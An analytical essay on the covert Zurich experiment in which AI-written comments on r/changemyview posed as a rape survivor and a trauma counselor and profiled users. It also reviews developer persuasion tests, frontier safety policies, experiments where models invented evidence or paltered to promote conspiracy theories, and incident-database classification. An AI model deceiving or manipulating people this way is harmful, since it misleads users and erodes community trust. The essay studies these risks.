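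Bioethicists accept that researchers sometimes cannot ask for consent first. Samia Hurst, of the University of Geneva, told Horizons that such a study should carry no more risk than daily life, address a question that no other method could answer, and produce knowledge worth the intrusion. She said the researchers should also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.

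The researchers argued that the risk was low because they had checked every comment for harmful content. But they let through comments in which the AI posed as an abuse survivor and a trauma counselor. Hurst thought that the AI's claim to be a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it on an ethics committee. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the low-risk claim. She called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and cited the reaction on the forum as evidence of harm, Retraction Watch reported. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated.

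The team always intended to disclose the experiment, and anyone who plans to tell people they have been deceived should expect some of them to be angry. This holds even if, as one reply goes, users became upset when they learned about the experiment and not when they read the comments. Zurich's checklist defines deception partly by whether people would see themselves as deceived once they found out.

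Critics disagreed about whether deception could ever have been acceptable here. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that research with high social value can sometimes justify it, but stressed that consent underpins respect for people. Matt Hodgkinson, of the Directory of Open Access Journals, also thought deception could be acceptable in research but doubted that this case was reasonable. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, was firmer and thought researchers should hold themselves to higher standards at a time when people criticize technology companies for disregarding users' autonomy. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Hodgkinson's and Véliz's comments to New Scientist.

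Other critics were more concerned about the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether CMV could still serve its purpose if its users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. She was warning of a risk, not reporting a measured decline, but CMV depends unusually heavily on good faith. A loss of trust could also harm people who never received an AI comment, which a committee that considers only risks to individual participants might overlook.

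The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) and wrote that it had wronged the marginalized groups whose members the AI impersonated. The coalition also feared that the experiment would hurt other researchers, because companies have cited past scandals as a reason to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users. It suspects that companies are running many more such experiments with less oversight. It presents no evidence for this, although secret experiments would leave little. The coalition wants laws that would make companies disclose experiments on the public.

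### Who could have given permission

The team could have asked the moderators beforehand without telling the posters, and if the moderators had agreed to keep the secret, the experiment could have run unchanged. So the claim that disclosure would have ruined the study does not explain why the team did not ask them. A more likely explanation is that the moderators would have refused, as they later confirmed.

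Hurst compared the situation to research in a school, where a scientist asks the administration before approaching the pupils. She considered the moderators the equivalent authority on CMV, and would have required their approval and a chance for users to withdraw their data afterwards. One moderator pointed Retraction Watch to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part and said that the forum gladly helped researchers who approached it first, but he objected to researchers "actively manipulating" members instead of observing them.

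If moderators had a veto over research, those running a forum that spreads medical hoaxes would probably block researchers from testing corrections there. Zurich's 2026 checklist allows for such cases by letting researchers justify breaking local rules. CMV is a poor candidate for this exception because its rule against undisclosed AI protects users from the kind of experiment the team wanted to run.

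### Could the team have tested its question openly?

Whether secrecy was necessary matters under Zurich's rules, under which a study is ethically sound only if it follows the Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines, among others. Those guidelines, as quoted in the committee's 2025 tips, allow deception only if the expected benefits outweigh it and the research could not achieve its purpose without it.

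The project's stated aim of reducing polarization could also be pursued with a bot that can be open about being an AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, who also work at the University of Zurich, tested one in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025). In two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups of four or five discussed in a chatroom for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and introduced an argument that nobody had mentioned, beginning "Have you considered".

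In the second experiment, the researchers randomly varied how the bot appeared to participants. The table shows how many distinct arguments the groups raised on average.

| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

A bot that openly called itself an AI moderator still significantly increased the number of different arguments each person mentioned. Its advantage was 1.2 arguments per group, compared with 2.0 for the moderator without an AI label. That difference was not statistically significant, but the label may have weakened the effect. With either kind of moderator, participants felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

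Vuk and colleagues counted arguments but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so their results cannot replace the Zurich team's. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to doing so, because their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. If that held on CMV, the Zurich team could have labeled its comments as AI-written and obtained similar success rates, perhaps without breaking the rule against undisclosed AI.

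There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. Paid survey participants have no particular objection to talking to a machine, but many CMV users go there to talk to people, and some would probably have ignored a labeled comment or refused it a delta on principle. Labels can also appear to make no difference because people miss them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label barely affected how people rated a text about nutrition. Only about 42 percent of those who saw the labeled version reported that it had mentioned a source.

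The researchers also wanted to know what a hidden persuader could achieve, which a labeled account cannot fully show. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of CMV discussions, without experimenting on the forum's users, but that method could not show how posters would respond in a live discussion. The team was right that a study of undisclosed AI comments on CMV had to leave them undisclosed, at least while it was running.

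That argument applies only to concealing the AI. It does not justify inventing a rape survivor or a trauma counselor, since the models could have argued from evidence without claiming to be anyone. The experiment also had no comparison group that could measure the effect of inventing such people, which would be worth knowing because a real propagandist might well do it.

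## How the model developers responded and what they test themselves

The Zurich team wrote its comments with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. There is no known public statement from any of the three companies about the experiment or the GPT-4 debates. Neither Ho's article nor Retraction Watch's first report includes a comment from a developer or mentions asking for one, so the lack of known statements is not evidence of what the companies thought.

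Critics cited Reddit's own rule against impersonation, and a CMV moderator told Retraction Watch that it would be "a stretch" to deny that the accounts had deceptively impersonated people. OpenAI prohibited using its products for manipulating political views and for political campaigning or lobbying. The comments took sides on political questions but were not written for a campaign, so the ban on campaigning and lobbying probably did not cover them. Whether they broke the ban on manipulation depends on what counts as manipulation. If deceiving the reader is enough, posing as a rape survivor in a policy debate would qualify.

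A company can enforce such rules only if it can see how customers use its models. Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.1 405B and run it on their own machines, where Meta cannot monitor how they use it. And a developer who read the team's instructions for profiling users would have seen a false statement that the users had consented.

### OpenAI's test on archived CMV posts

OpenAI had also been using CMV to study persuasion. In December 2024, while the Zurich accounts were active, it published results from a test built on old discussions from the forum. The results appeared in the system card for its o1 models, a document describing a model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2024).

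OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models answer the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with a reply from either a person or a model and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one, a figure it calls a percentile.

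GPT-4o and the three o1 models all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI used the term "clear superhuman performance" only for scores above the 95th percentile. The 2022 version of ChatGPT had reached the 38th, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

That headline misdescribes the measure, which compares replies rather than users. The Zurich team ranked users by the share of their comments that earned a delta, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

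OpenAI does not explain how it counted ties, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If evaluators gave model and human replies each of the five ratings equally often, a fifth of all pairs would tie and the model would score higher in another 40 percent. If OpenAI counted only outright wins, a model as persuasive as people would then land at the 40th percentile, and the 2022 model's 38 would be close to parity. If it split ties evenly, parity would be 50, and the 2022 model was clearly worse.

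The human baseline is also uncertain. OpenAI describes the human replies as "persuasive", while Ars Technica describes a comparison with random humans. If OpenAI chose only replies that had changed someone's view, its baseline was much stronger than the Zurich team's, which was the average CMV comment.

The larger difference is in what the two teams measured. OpenAI's evaluators judged how persuasive a reply was, whether or not they held the opinion it attacked. A reader can admire an argument for removing shoes in other people's houses without having opposed the practice. In the Zurich experiment, the judge was usually the person who held the opinion.

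On the other hand, OpenAI's evaluators read every reply under the same conditions, so a model gained nothing from answering first. The test also deceived no one on the forum. It is the better comparison of written arguments. However, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit's content, so the models may have already seen some of the discussions, including the replies that changed people's minds.

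OpenAI rated o1's persuasiveness "medium" overall, writing that its arguments were about as persuasive as human ones but no better than those of top writers. That description is modest, since o1's replies beat human replies in at least four of every five comparisons. The rating mattered because OpenAI (2024) at the time allowed itself to release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

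The other tests in the system card were further from ordinary persuasion:

- People compared short political messages by different models. An o1 model without safeguards won 47.1 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The version with safeguards refused to write the messages.
- In a simulated fraud, o1 tried to talk GPT-4o out of some of an imaginary $100. The version with safeguards got a payment in 27 percent of 1,000 conversations, but only 4 percent of the money.
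- In a word game, o1 tried to make GPT-4o say a secret word without noticing the attempt. The o1 models won about 20 percent more often than GPT-4o did in the same role.

The last two tests measure how well one model can influence another. They are cheap to repeat for every new model, but what persuades GPT-4o may not persuade people, and vice versa.

Anthropic had run a simpler study in April 2024, in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from arguments written by people.

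### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped persuasion and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The CMV moderators announced the Zurich experiment eleven days later, so the change was not a reaction to the public dispute.

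Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which of the five they failed. It also left persuasion off its list of risks that do not yet qualify but that it wants to study further.

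OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its instructions to models, and investigations of misuse after release. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labeling the origin of AI-generated content. Such labels work better for images and video, which can carry hidden data, than for text pasted into a forum comment.

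Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or people living under authoritarian governments. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. He noted that the political effects of AI persuasion were "still a contested issue."

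An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended the change. He thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which he considered vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack and hard to evaluate before release. But OpenAI had been evaluating it before release, and its last results under the old policy were only a few months old. For the *o3-mini system card*, for example, it had run two persuasion tests with human raters on a nearly finished version of the model.

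In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that persuasion might have failed, the last, which requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted that there is little need to track a harm people can deal with once it starts. But he thought persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo, and that a company should measure such risks long before they become dangerous.

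The evidence so far favors OpenAI's view that persuasion can be undone. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which compared models with champion debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared at a follow-up five to ten months later. It is also plausible to exclude persuasion because it is not "net new", since propagandists could already hire people to argue online in 2021. But that criterion also takes cost into account, and a model's arguments are far cheaper than those of hired people.

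Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on measurement. The threshold for severe harm is so high that a model could become much more persuasive than any person without clearly meeting it, and the new policy did not oblige OpenAI to check whether this had happened. Outside researchers can still check, but usually only after the model is released.

### Google starts tracking manipulation

Five months later, in September, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests for such manipulation.

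The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets the threshold for manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm reasonably expected to result. Google still calls this threshold exploratory. The same version introduced lower thresholds for some other dangers, to catch harm that is significant without being severe, but it did not add one for manipulation.

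Google recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches the threshold, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI apparently decided not to track persuasion at all because of similar considerations.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first test under the new policy. In the main experiment, 421 of 610 British participants talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on one side of the topic. Google measured how participants' opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

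Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. The newer model used manipulative techniques more often, but Google found no significant difference in how much the two influenced people. With 610 participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the threshold.

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues extended this work to India and the United States, and to finance and health as well as public policy. They also added a condition in which the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers explicitly asked for them, and was least effective on health, where it tried to influence which dietary supplements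 people chose. The meta-analysis of earlier studies found that models did better on health than on politics, but it compared them with human writers rather than with information cards.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the settings where people will use it, because results differed between subjects and countries. Google based its decision about Gemini 3 Pro largely on a single test in Britain, which cannot establish that the model is safe everywhere.

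### The European definition

European rules also focus on harmful results. The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to follow, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Goldman and Kahn reported that during the drafting of the code, some members of the European Parliament complained that a new draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

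Under such a definition, most of the Zurich comments would probably not count as harmful manipulation. A poster who changes his mind about teachers' pay because of an invented story has been deceived, but it is hard to call the result significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also count attempts to manipulate, because an attempt wrongs the person even if it fails, and because before release a company can observe its model's behavior more reliably than the eventual consequences.

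They also point out that no ethics committee should let researchers seriously harm participants, so an experiment can measure only small harms, such as a badly chosen donation. Judging whether a model has reached a threshold defined by severe harm therefore always involves some guessing from evidence of milder harms.

### What models refuse to argue

A developer can also limit what its models are willing to argue. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested how well such limits work. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

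The table shows the results when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every row except the third.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
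| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

With OpenAI's safeguards in place, the standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily and about as successfully as the version from which the researchers had removed them. It was also about as good at arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 12.9 points.

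Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its success in promoting the theories by about two-thirds and left its success in refuting them nearly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory as the researchers asked, its effect was still 64 percent of what it had been without the instruction.

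Costello and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model can list real government secrets, leave out the context, and let the reader conclude that the government is hiding another, all without making a claim that fact-checkers would correct.

An instruction to be accurate doesn't protect anyone from propagandists, because they would leave it out. It is useful mainly as evidence of what developers could build into a model, and GPT-5.2's behavior shows that such safeguards are possible. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to argue for a participant's conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent, even though its instructions permitted it to lie. Participants assigned to these conversations ended up believing their theory less.

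So the only one of the four newer models that mostly refused came from the company that had stopped tracking persuasion. Google had started tracking it, but its model usually complied, and most of the claims that model made were false. A company's list of tracked risks is apparently a poor guide to how its models behave when someone asks them to mislead people. This does not show that the policies had the wrong effect. Google's threshold concerns severe harm on a large scale, and King notes that Google's manipulation research is separate from its tests of safeguards on what models write. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the experiment was running.

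Safeguards of this kind would have done little to stop the Zurich experiment. The team had told its models not to lie about facts and real events, and most of its topics were matters of opinion, where a model can honestly argue either side. The commenter's life story was false, but no fact-checker could look it up.

Costello and colleagues also found that correcting participants after the conversation brought their belief below its starting level. They told participants that the model might have lied, and a second model rebutted its false claims one by one. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, rose to 99 percent after talking with GPT-4o, and dropped to 10 percent after the correction. But the second model had the full transcript of the first conversation and responded immediately, and people misled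 outside an experiment rarely get such a fast or complete correction.

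## Was the incident the capability or the deployment?

The developers' policies concern what their models can do, while most critics of the Zurich experiment objected to how the researchers used them. Public catalogs of harm from AI similarly distinguish a danger from an event that hurts someone. Two of them have definitions detailed enough to apply to this case.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

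- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Misuse counts as use, so an incident doesn't require a faulty model. A community can be a group of people who share an activity, so CMV is one.

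The AI Incident Database uses similar categories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event that allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment and in which "an AI system is implicated". An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", which is close to the OECD's hazard. For example, a paper showing that a kind of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue. The database added this category because such reports had piled up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the database's definition of an incident was "eventy", so it excluded risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

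The database records allegations, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. They also treat near misses differently, which matters for the 21 Zurich accounts that Reddit hid. If an outside filter kept users from reading a deceptive comment, the database would count that as a near harm, and therefore an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. There was still no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

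### Incident 1043

The AI Incident Database filed the Zurich experiment as incident 1043. The table shows the main parts of the entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 26 April 2025 |
| Deployer | University of Zurich researchers |
| Harmed party | Reddit users on r/changemyview |
| Developer | Large language model developers, unnamed |
| Main cause | Human |
| Intent | Intentional |
| Risk category | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

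The entry uses the date of the moderators' announcement, more than five months after the experiment began. Under the current guide, editors should use the date of the event or of the first harm, and a later date only if they cannot establish either. According to a note in the entry, nobody had confirmed when the experiment started and ended. The date is therefore probably a stopgap rather than a judgment that users were harmed only when they found out.

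The last three rows come from an MIT classification scheme. According to MIT, a language model assigns the categories after reading the reports in the database. The risk category belongs to a broader group called "Malicious actors & misuse". "Malicious" poorly describes researchers who planned to reveal what they had done, though "targeted manipulation" fits the profiling and the invented identities.

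The entry's description lists those identities, the profiling, emotional manipulation and broken rules. It does not mention how many people changed their minds.

### The case that the deployment was the incident

On one view, that omission is correct. The team had models pose as a rape survivor and a trauma counselor, guess strangers' ethnicity and politics from their old posts, and argue with those strangers without their consent. If this wronged them, it did so whether or not the models changed anyone's mind.

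The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the researchers had failed the users whom the AI may have manipulated, the marginalized groups it impersonated, the forum as a place for civil debate, and other researchers, who need the public's trust. Only the complaint about manipulated users depends much on whether the comments persuaded anyone.

The AI was a real part of the harm, although a skeptic might call this an ordinary research scandal because a person could have told the same lies. Atherton and McGregor's test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If all 1,783 comments were as long as the median archived comment, they would total about 400,000 words, as much as four or five novels. Few researchers would have written that much and profiled the posters by hand, and users objected partly to having argued with a machine.

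Which of the OECD's four harms occurred is less certain. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics may have violated their right to privacy, but the posts were public, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on this. The other possible harm is to a community. The database records allegations, so an entry requires less proof.

### The case that the capability matters more

Someone can condemn the experiment and still think its critics were worried about the smaller problem. The team had stopped using its accounts before CMV's users learned about them, but anyone with an account could still use the models to argue persuasively while posing as a person. Newer models have since beaten champion debaters. Stricter ethics committees mainly restrain people who would have disclosed their work anyway, because propagandists don't seek ethics approval.

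The researchers defended themselves in similar terms, saying their results would help communities protect themselves against more dangerous manipulation that attackers could already carry out, according to Novyny.LIVE's *The scandal over the secret AI experiment erupted on Reddit*. Salvi and colleagues, whose own study caused no scandal, also urged researchers and platforms to "seriously consider the threat" of models spreading division and propaganda, as Science Media Centre Spain reported. Jaidka and Ahmed justify studying the archived comments partly by arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk.

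Real operations can also be much larger than the Zurich team's experiment, which used 34 accounts. X uncovered a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which used AI-generated content to influence American debate about data centers and energy, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026).

It is unclear whether the outcry drew attention away from the capability. The database lists six reports under incident 1043. Their headlines use words such as "unauthorized", "secret" and "unethical", and none mentions how well the comments worked. But the editors chose these reports to document a harm, so they are a skewed sample of the coverage. The scandal also brought the team's abstract far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

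Whether the capability is graver than the deployment depends on how likely it is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. The Zurich comparison with human commenters was flawed, and later field research suggests that reaching people is harder than persuading them once they listen. Calling the capability graver therefore means ranking an uncertain risk to millions above a definite wrong to perhaps 1,500 posters, and reasonable people can disagree about that ranking.

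### The case for separating them

A third position is that the experiment provided evidence of a hazard, the models' ability to persuade, and was also an incident because of how the team ran it. The hazard came from the companies that gave the models this ability, and the incident came from the researchers' decision to use it secretly. The two also need different remedies, because an ethics committee cannot make GPT-4o less persuasive and retraining it would not have obtained anyone's consent.

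The database's procedures make it hard to separate the capability from the deployment. Editors mark each report as either an incident or an issue, and they choose "incident" if it describes a harmful event. A paper that demonstrates a danger by harming people is therefore classified by the harm it caused. That may be why the entry for incident 1043 contains so little about what the models could do.

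### Persuasion with consent, and deception without persuasion

The GPT-4 debates test these positions because they showed a broadly similar capability with participants who had agreed to take part, and as far as anyone knows they harmed nobody. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI news and labels each event. Its *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024) concludes that the study "qualifies as an AI Hazard rather than an AI Incident". A language model wrote that explanation, but it applies the definition correctly, because showing that a model is persuasive is not enough to create an incident.

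The participants knew that their opponents were trying to persuade them, but the field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that researchers can sometimes test covert persuasion with consent too.

If the Zurich comments had instead earned no deltas, the rape survivor would still have been invented, the team would still have profiled people, and the description of incident 1043 could stay as it is. But the hazard would look smaller, because the models would have failed in a realistic setting, and the experiment would have been harder to defend as a warning to the public. The wrong is therefore separate from the hazard, since most of it would remain even if the hazard looked smaller.

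A real Reddit experiment comes close to this imaginary one. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) chose 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of their writers an award worth a dollar. Each award came from an account that looked like either a person or a bot, with a message praising the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explaining that the post had won a lottery. The researchers had ethics approval but did not ask the recipients for consent, and they acknowledge "a mild form of deception". The awards did not make people more active. Recipients of the bot's lottery awards wrote slightly less over the next 12 hours, though the researchers had not corrected that result for multiple comparisons. The researchers decided it would be ethically problematic to collect more data, because the awards did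 not seem to benefit anyone.

This experiment would probably not count as an AI incident under either definition. The messages were fixed sentences, and the researchers used GPT-4 only to help exclude posts on sensitive subjects such as trauma and serious illness. An undeserved compliment from a stranger also does little damage. So deceiving people without their consent is not enough to make an experiment an AI incident either. The Zurich case differs because AI wrote the false personal testimony, sometimes about rape and abuse, and because the team profiled the people it was arguing with.

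The deployment was therefore the incident, and the capability was a hazard. This classification does not settle which deserves more concern or how much of the harm came from the persuasion itself.

### Is an unwanted change of view a harm?

CMV's posters had invited others to change the posters' minds. Someone who read a sound argument about teachers' pay and changed his opinion got what he had asked for, even if a machine wrote it. He did not want to hear from a machine, but that is an objection to the argument's source rather than to his new opinion.

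The OECD's definition has no category for a changed opinion as such. The nearest is disinformation, which Perset and Aranda place under breaches of fundamental rights. Atherton and McGregor's "epistemic integrity" is a closer match. An incident harms this interest when it seriously impairs people's ability to know, check or reason from reliable information.

Suppose a poster stopped supporting a ban on paid surrogacy because a language model, posing as a former surrogate mother, argued against it. His new opinion may be right, but he holds it partly because of an experience nobody had. If he learns the truth and still finds the other arguments convincing, he has lost little. If he feels cheated and returns to his old opinion, the comment misled him for as long as he believed it. The published accounts don't report how many posters reacted each way.

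Other researchers try to correct false beliefs they have caused. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments by Costello and colleagues in which the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective session before leaving. CMV's posters seem to have received no individual correction, so anyone who missed the moderators' announcement may still believe the surrogate mother exists.

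An unwanted change of view is harmful to the extent that it rests on deception. On CMV the harm was probably small for most people, since many of the topics were minor and such effects tend to fade. Most of the comments earned no delta, so counting only successful persuasion as harm would miss most of the deception.

### Does lost trust count?

The OECD's definition covers harm to communities, and Perset and Aranda mention damage to a community's "social fabric". The OECD's monitor has applied this idea to Reddit, where marketers flooded r/biohackers with fake posts to influence what chatbots recommend. Its *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) lists harm to the community's trust among the results. The European Union's definition of a "serious" incident is narrower. The version Perset and Aranda reproduce covers health, infrastructure, fundamental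 rights, property and the environment, but not communities.

A loss of trust on CMV would count under the OECD's definition, but nobody has measured one. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the experiment from the effect of disclosing it. Users had reason to lose trust when they learned about the accounts, and the forum might have carried on as before if the researchers had kept quiet. That does not make the disclosure the harmful act, because the users' earlier trust was partly mistaken. Some extra suspicion may be useful if other people are secretly running AI accounts there. In that case, part of the lost trust is a response to an existing hazard, and the experiment only made users aware of it sooner.

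An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards motivated people, but the awards given by Oda and colleagues did not. They speculate that declining trust online may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Reddit abolished its old award system in 2023 and later introduced a more commercial one.

Consent from every original poster would not have ruled out this kind of harm, because other people also read the discussions and replied to the comments.

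### A capability that was already public

People already knew about the alarming capability that the experiment is said to have revealed. Salvi and colleagues had posted their preprint in March 2024, eight months before the first Zurich comment, and the OECD's hazard entry about it is dated 15 April 2024. OpenAI published its own test on old CMV posts while the Zurich accounts were active. The Zurich researchers themselves argued in their defense that attackers could already do what they had done.

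The team was therefore testing whether a known capability also worked on a live forum whose users did not suspect it, rather than discovering a new capability. That was worth testing because success in a survey does not guarantee success elsewhere. For example, Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 write a public Reddit comment to go with each award, but found it extremely difficult to get varied comments that people would believe a human had written.

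But the public had already heard that models could be persuasive, so the field test was less urgent than a first warning would have been. The researchers had time to look for a forum that would agree to the test, or for a design that needed less deception.

### Who should report and who should act

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes systems through which companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident can report it to the institutions that oversee AI. Covert persuasion is a difficult case for such systems because the victims do not know it has happened. CMV's users could not report the experiment, and Reddit's filters had caught suspicious accounts without identifying a study. The model developers could have seen the requests for arguments, but not necessarily where the replies were posted. Only the researchers knew the whole story,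 so the duty to report had to fall on them, but they told the moderators too late to prevent anything.

The catalogs can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database needs a public source for each entry. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the relevant events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD is still developing a way for people to submit cases. Its monitor appears to have no entry for the Zurich experiment, although the Washington Post and others covered it. A year later, the OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* (2026) summarized several articles as warning of personalized persuasion, with no concrete incidents of harm reported yet. A low count of persuasion incidents in these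 catalogs is therefore poor evidence that few occur.

Who should act depends on whether the aim is to deal with the incident or the hazard. Atherton and McGregor list possible responses to an incident, including containing it, investigating it, holding people accountable, compensating victims and changing the rules. Reddit contained this one by banning the accounts, and the university warned the principal investigator and promised stricter ethics review. These responses suited the deployment because they applied to the people who ran it and the organizations that could stop another.

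The university and the volunteer moderators did little about the models' ability to persuade, which neither can change. Developers can test for it and limit how readily their models invent personal testimony, and platforms can look for coordinated accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed also want independent auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves credible, because they do not think labeling AI content is enough. For researchers, they suggest consulting communities and prohibiting impersonation in forums meant for debate.

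The database could help people studying the misuse of GPT-4o, Claude or Llama find this case by naming the models and their developers. An early version of the entry called the developers "unspecified", and the current one still names none. The Zurich abstract identifies models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it is not among the six reports attached to the entry. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess, but a source that identifies the models is enough. Under their guide, implicating a system does not mean that its developer broke the law.
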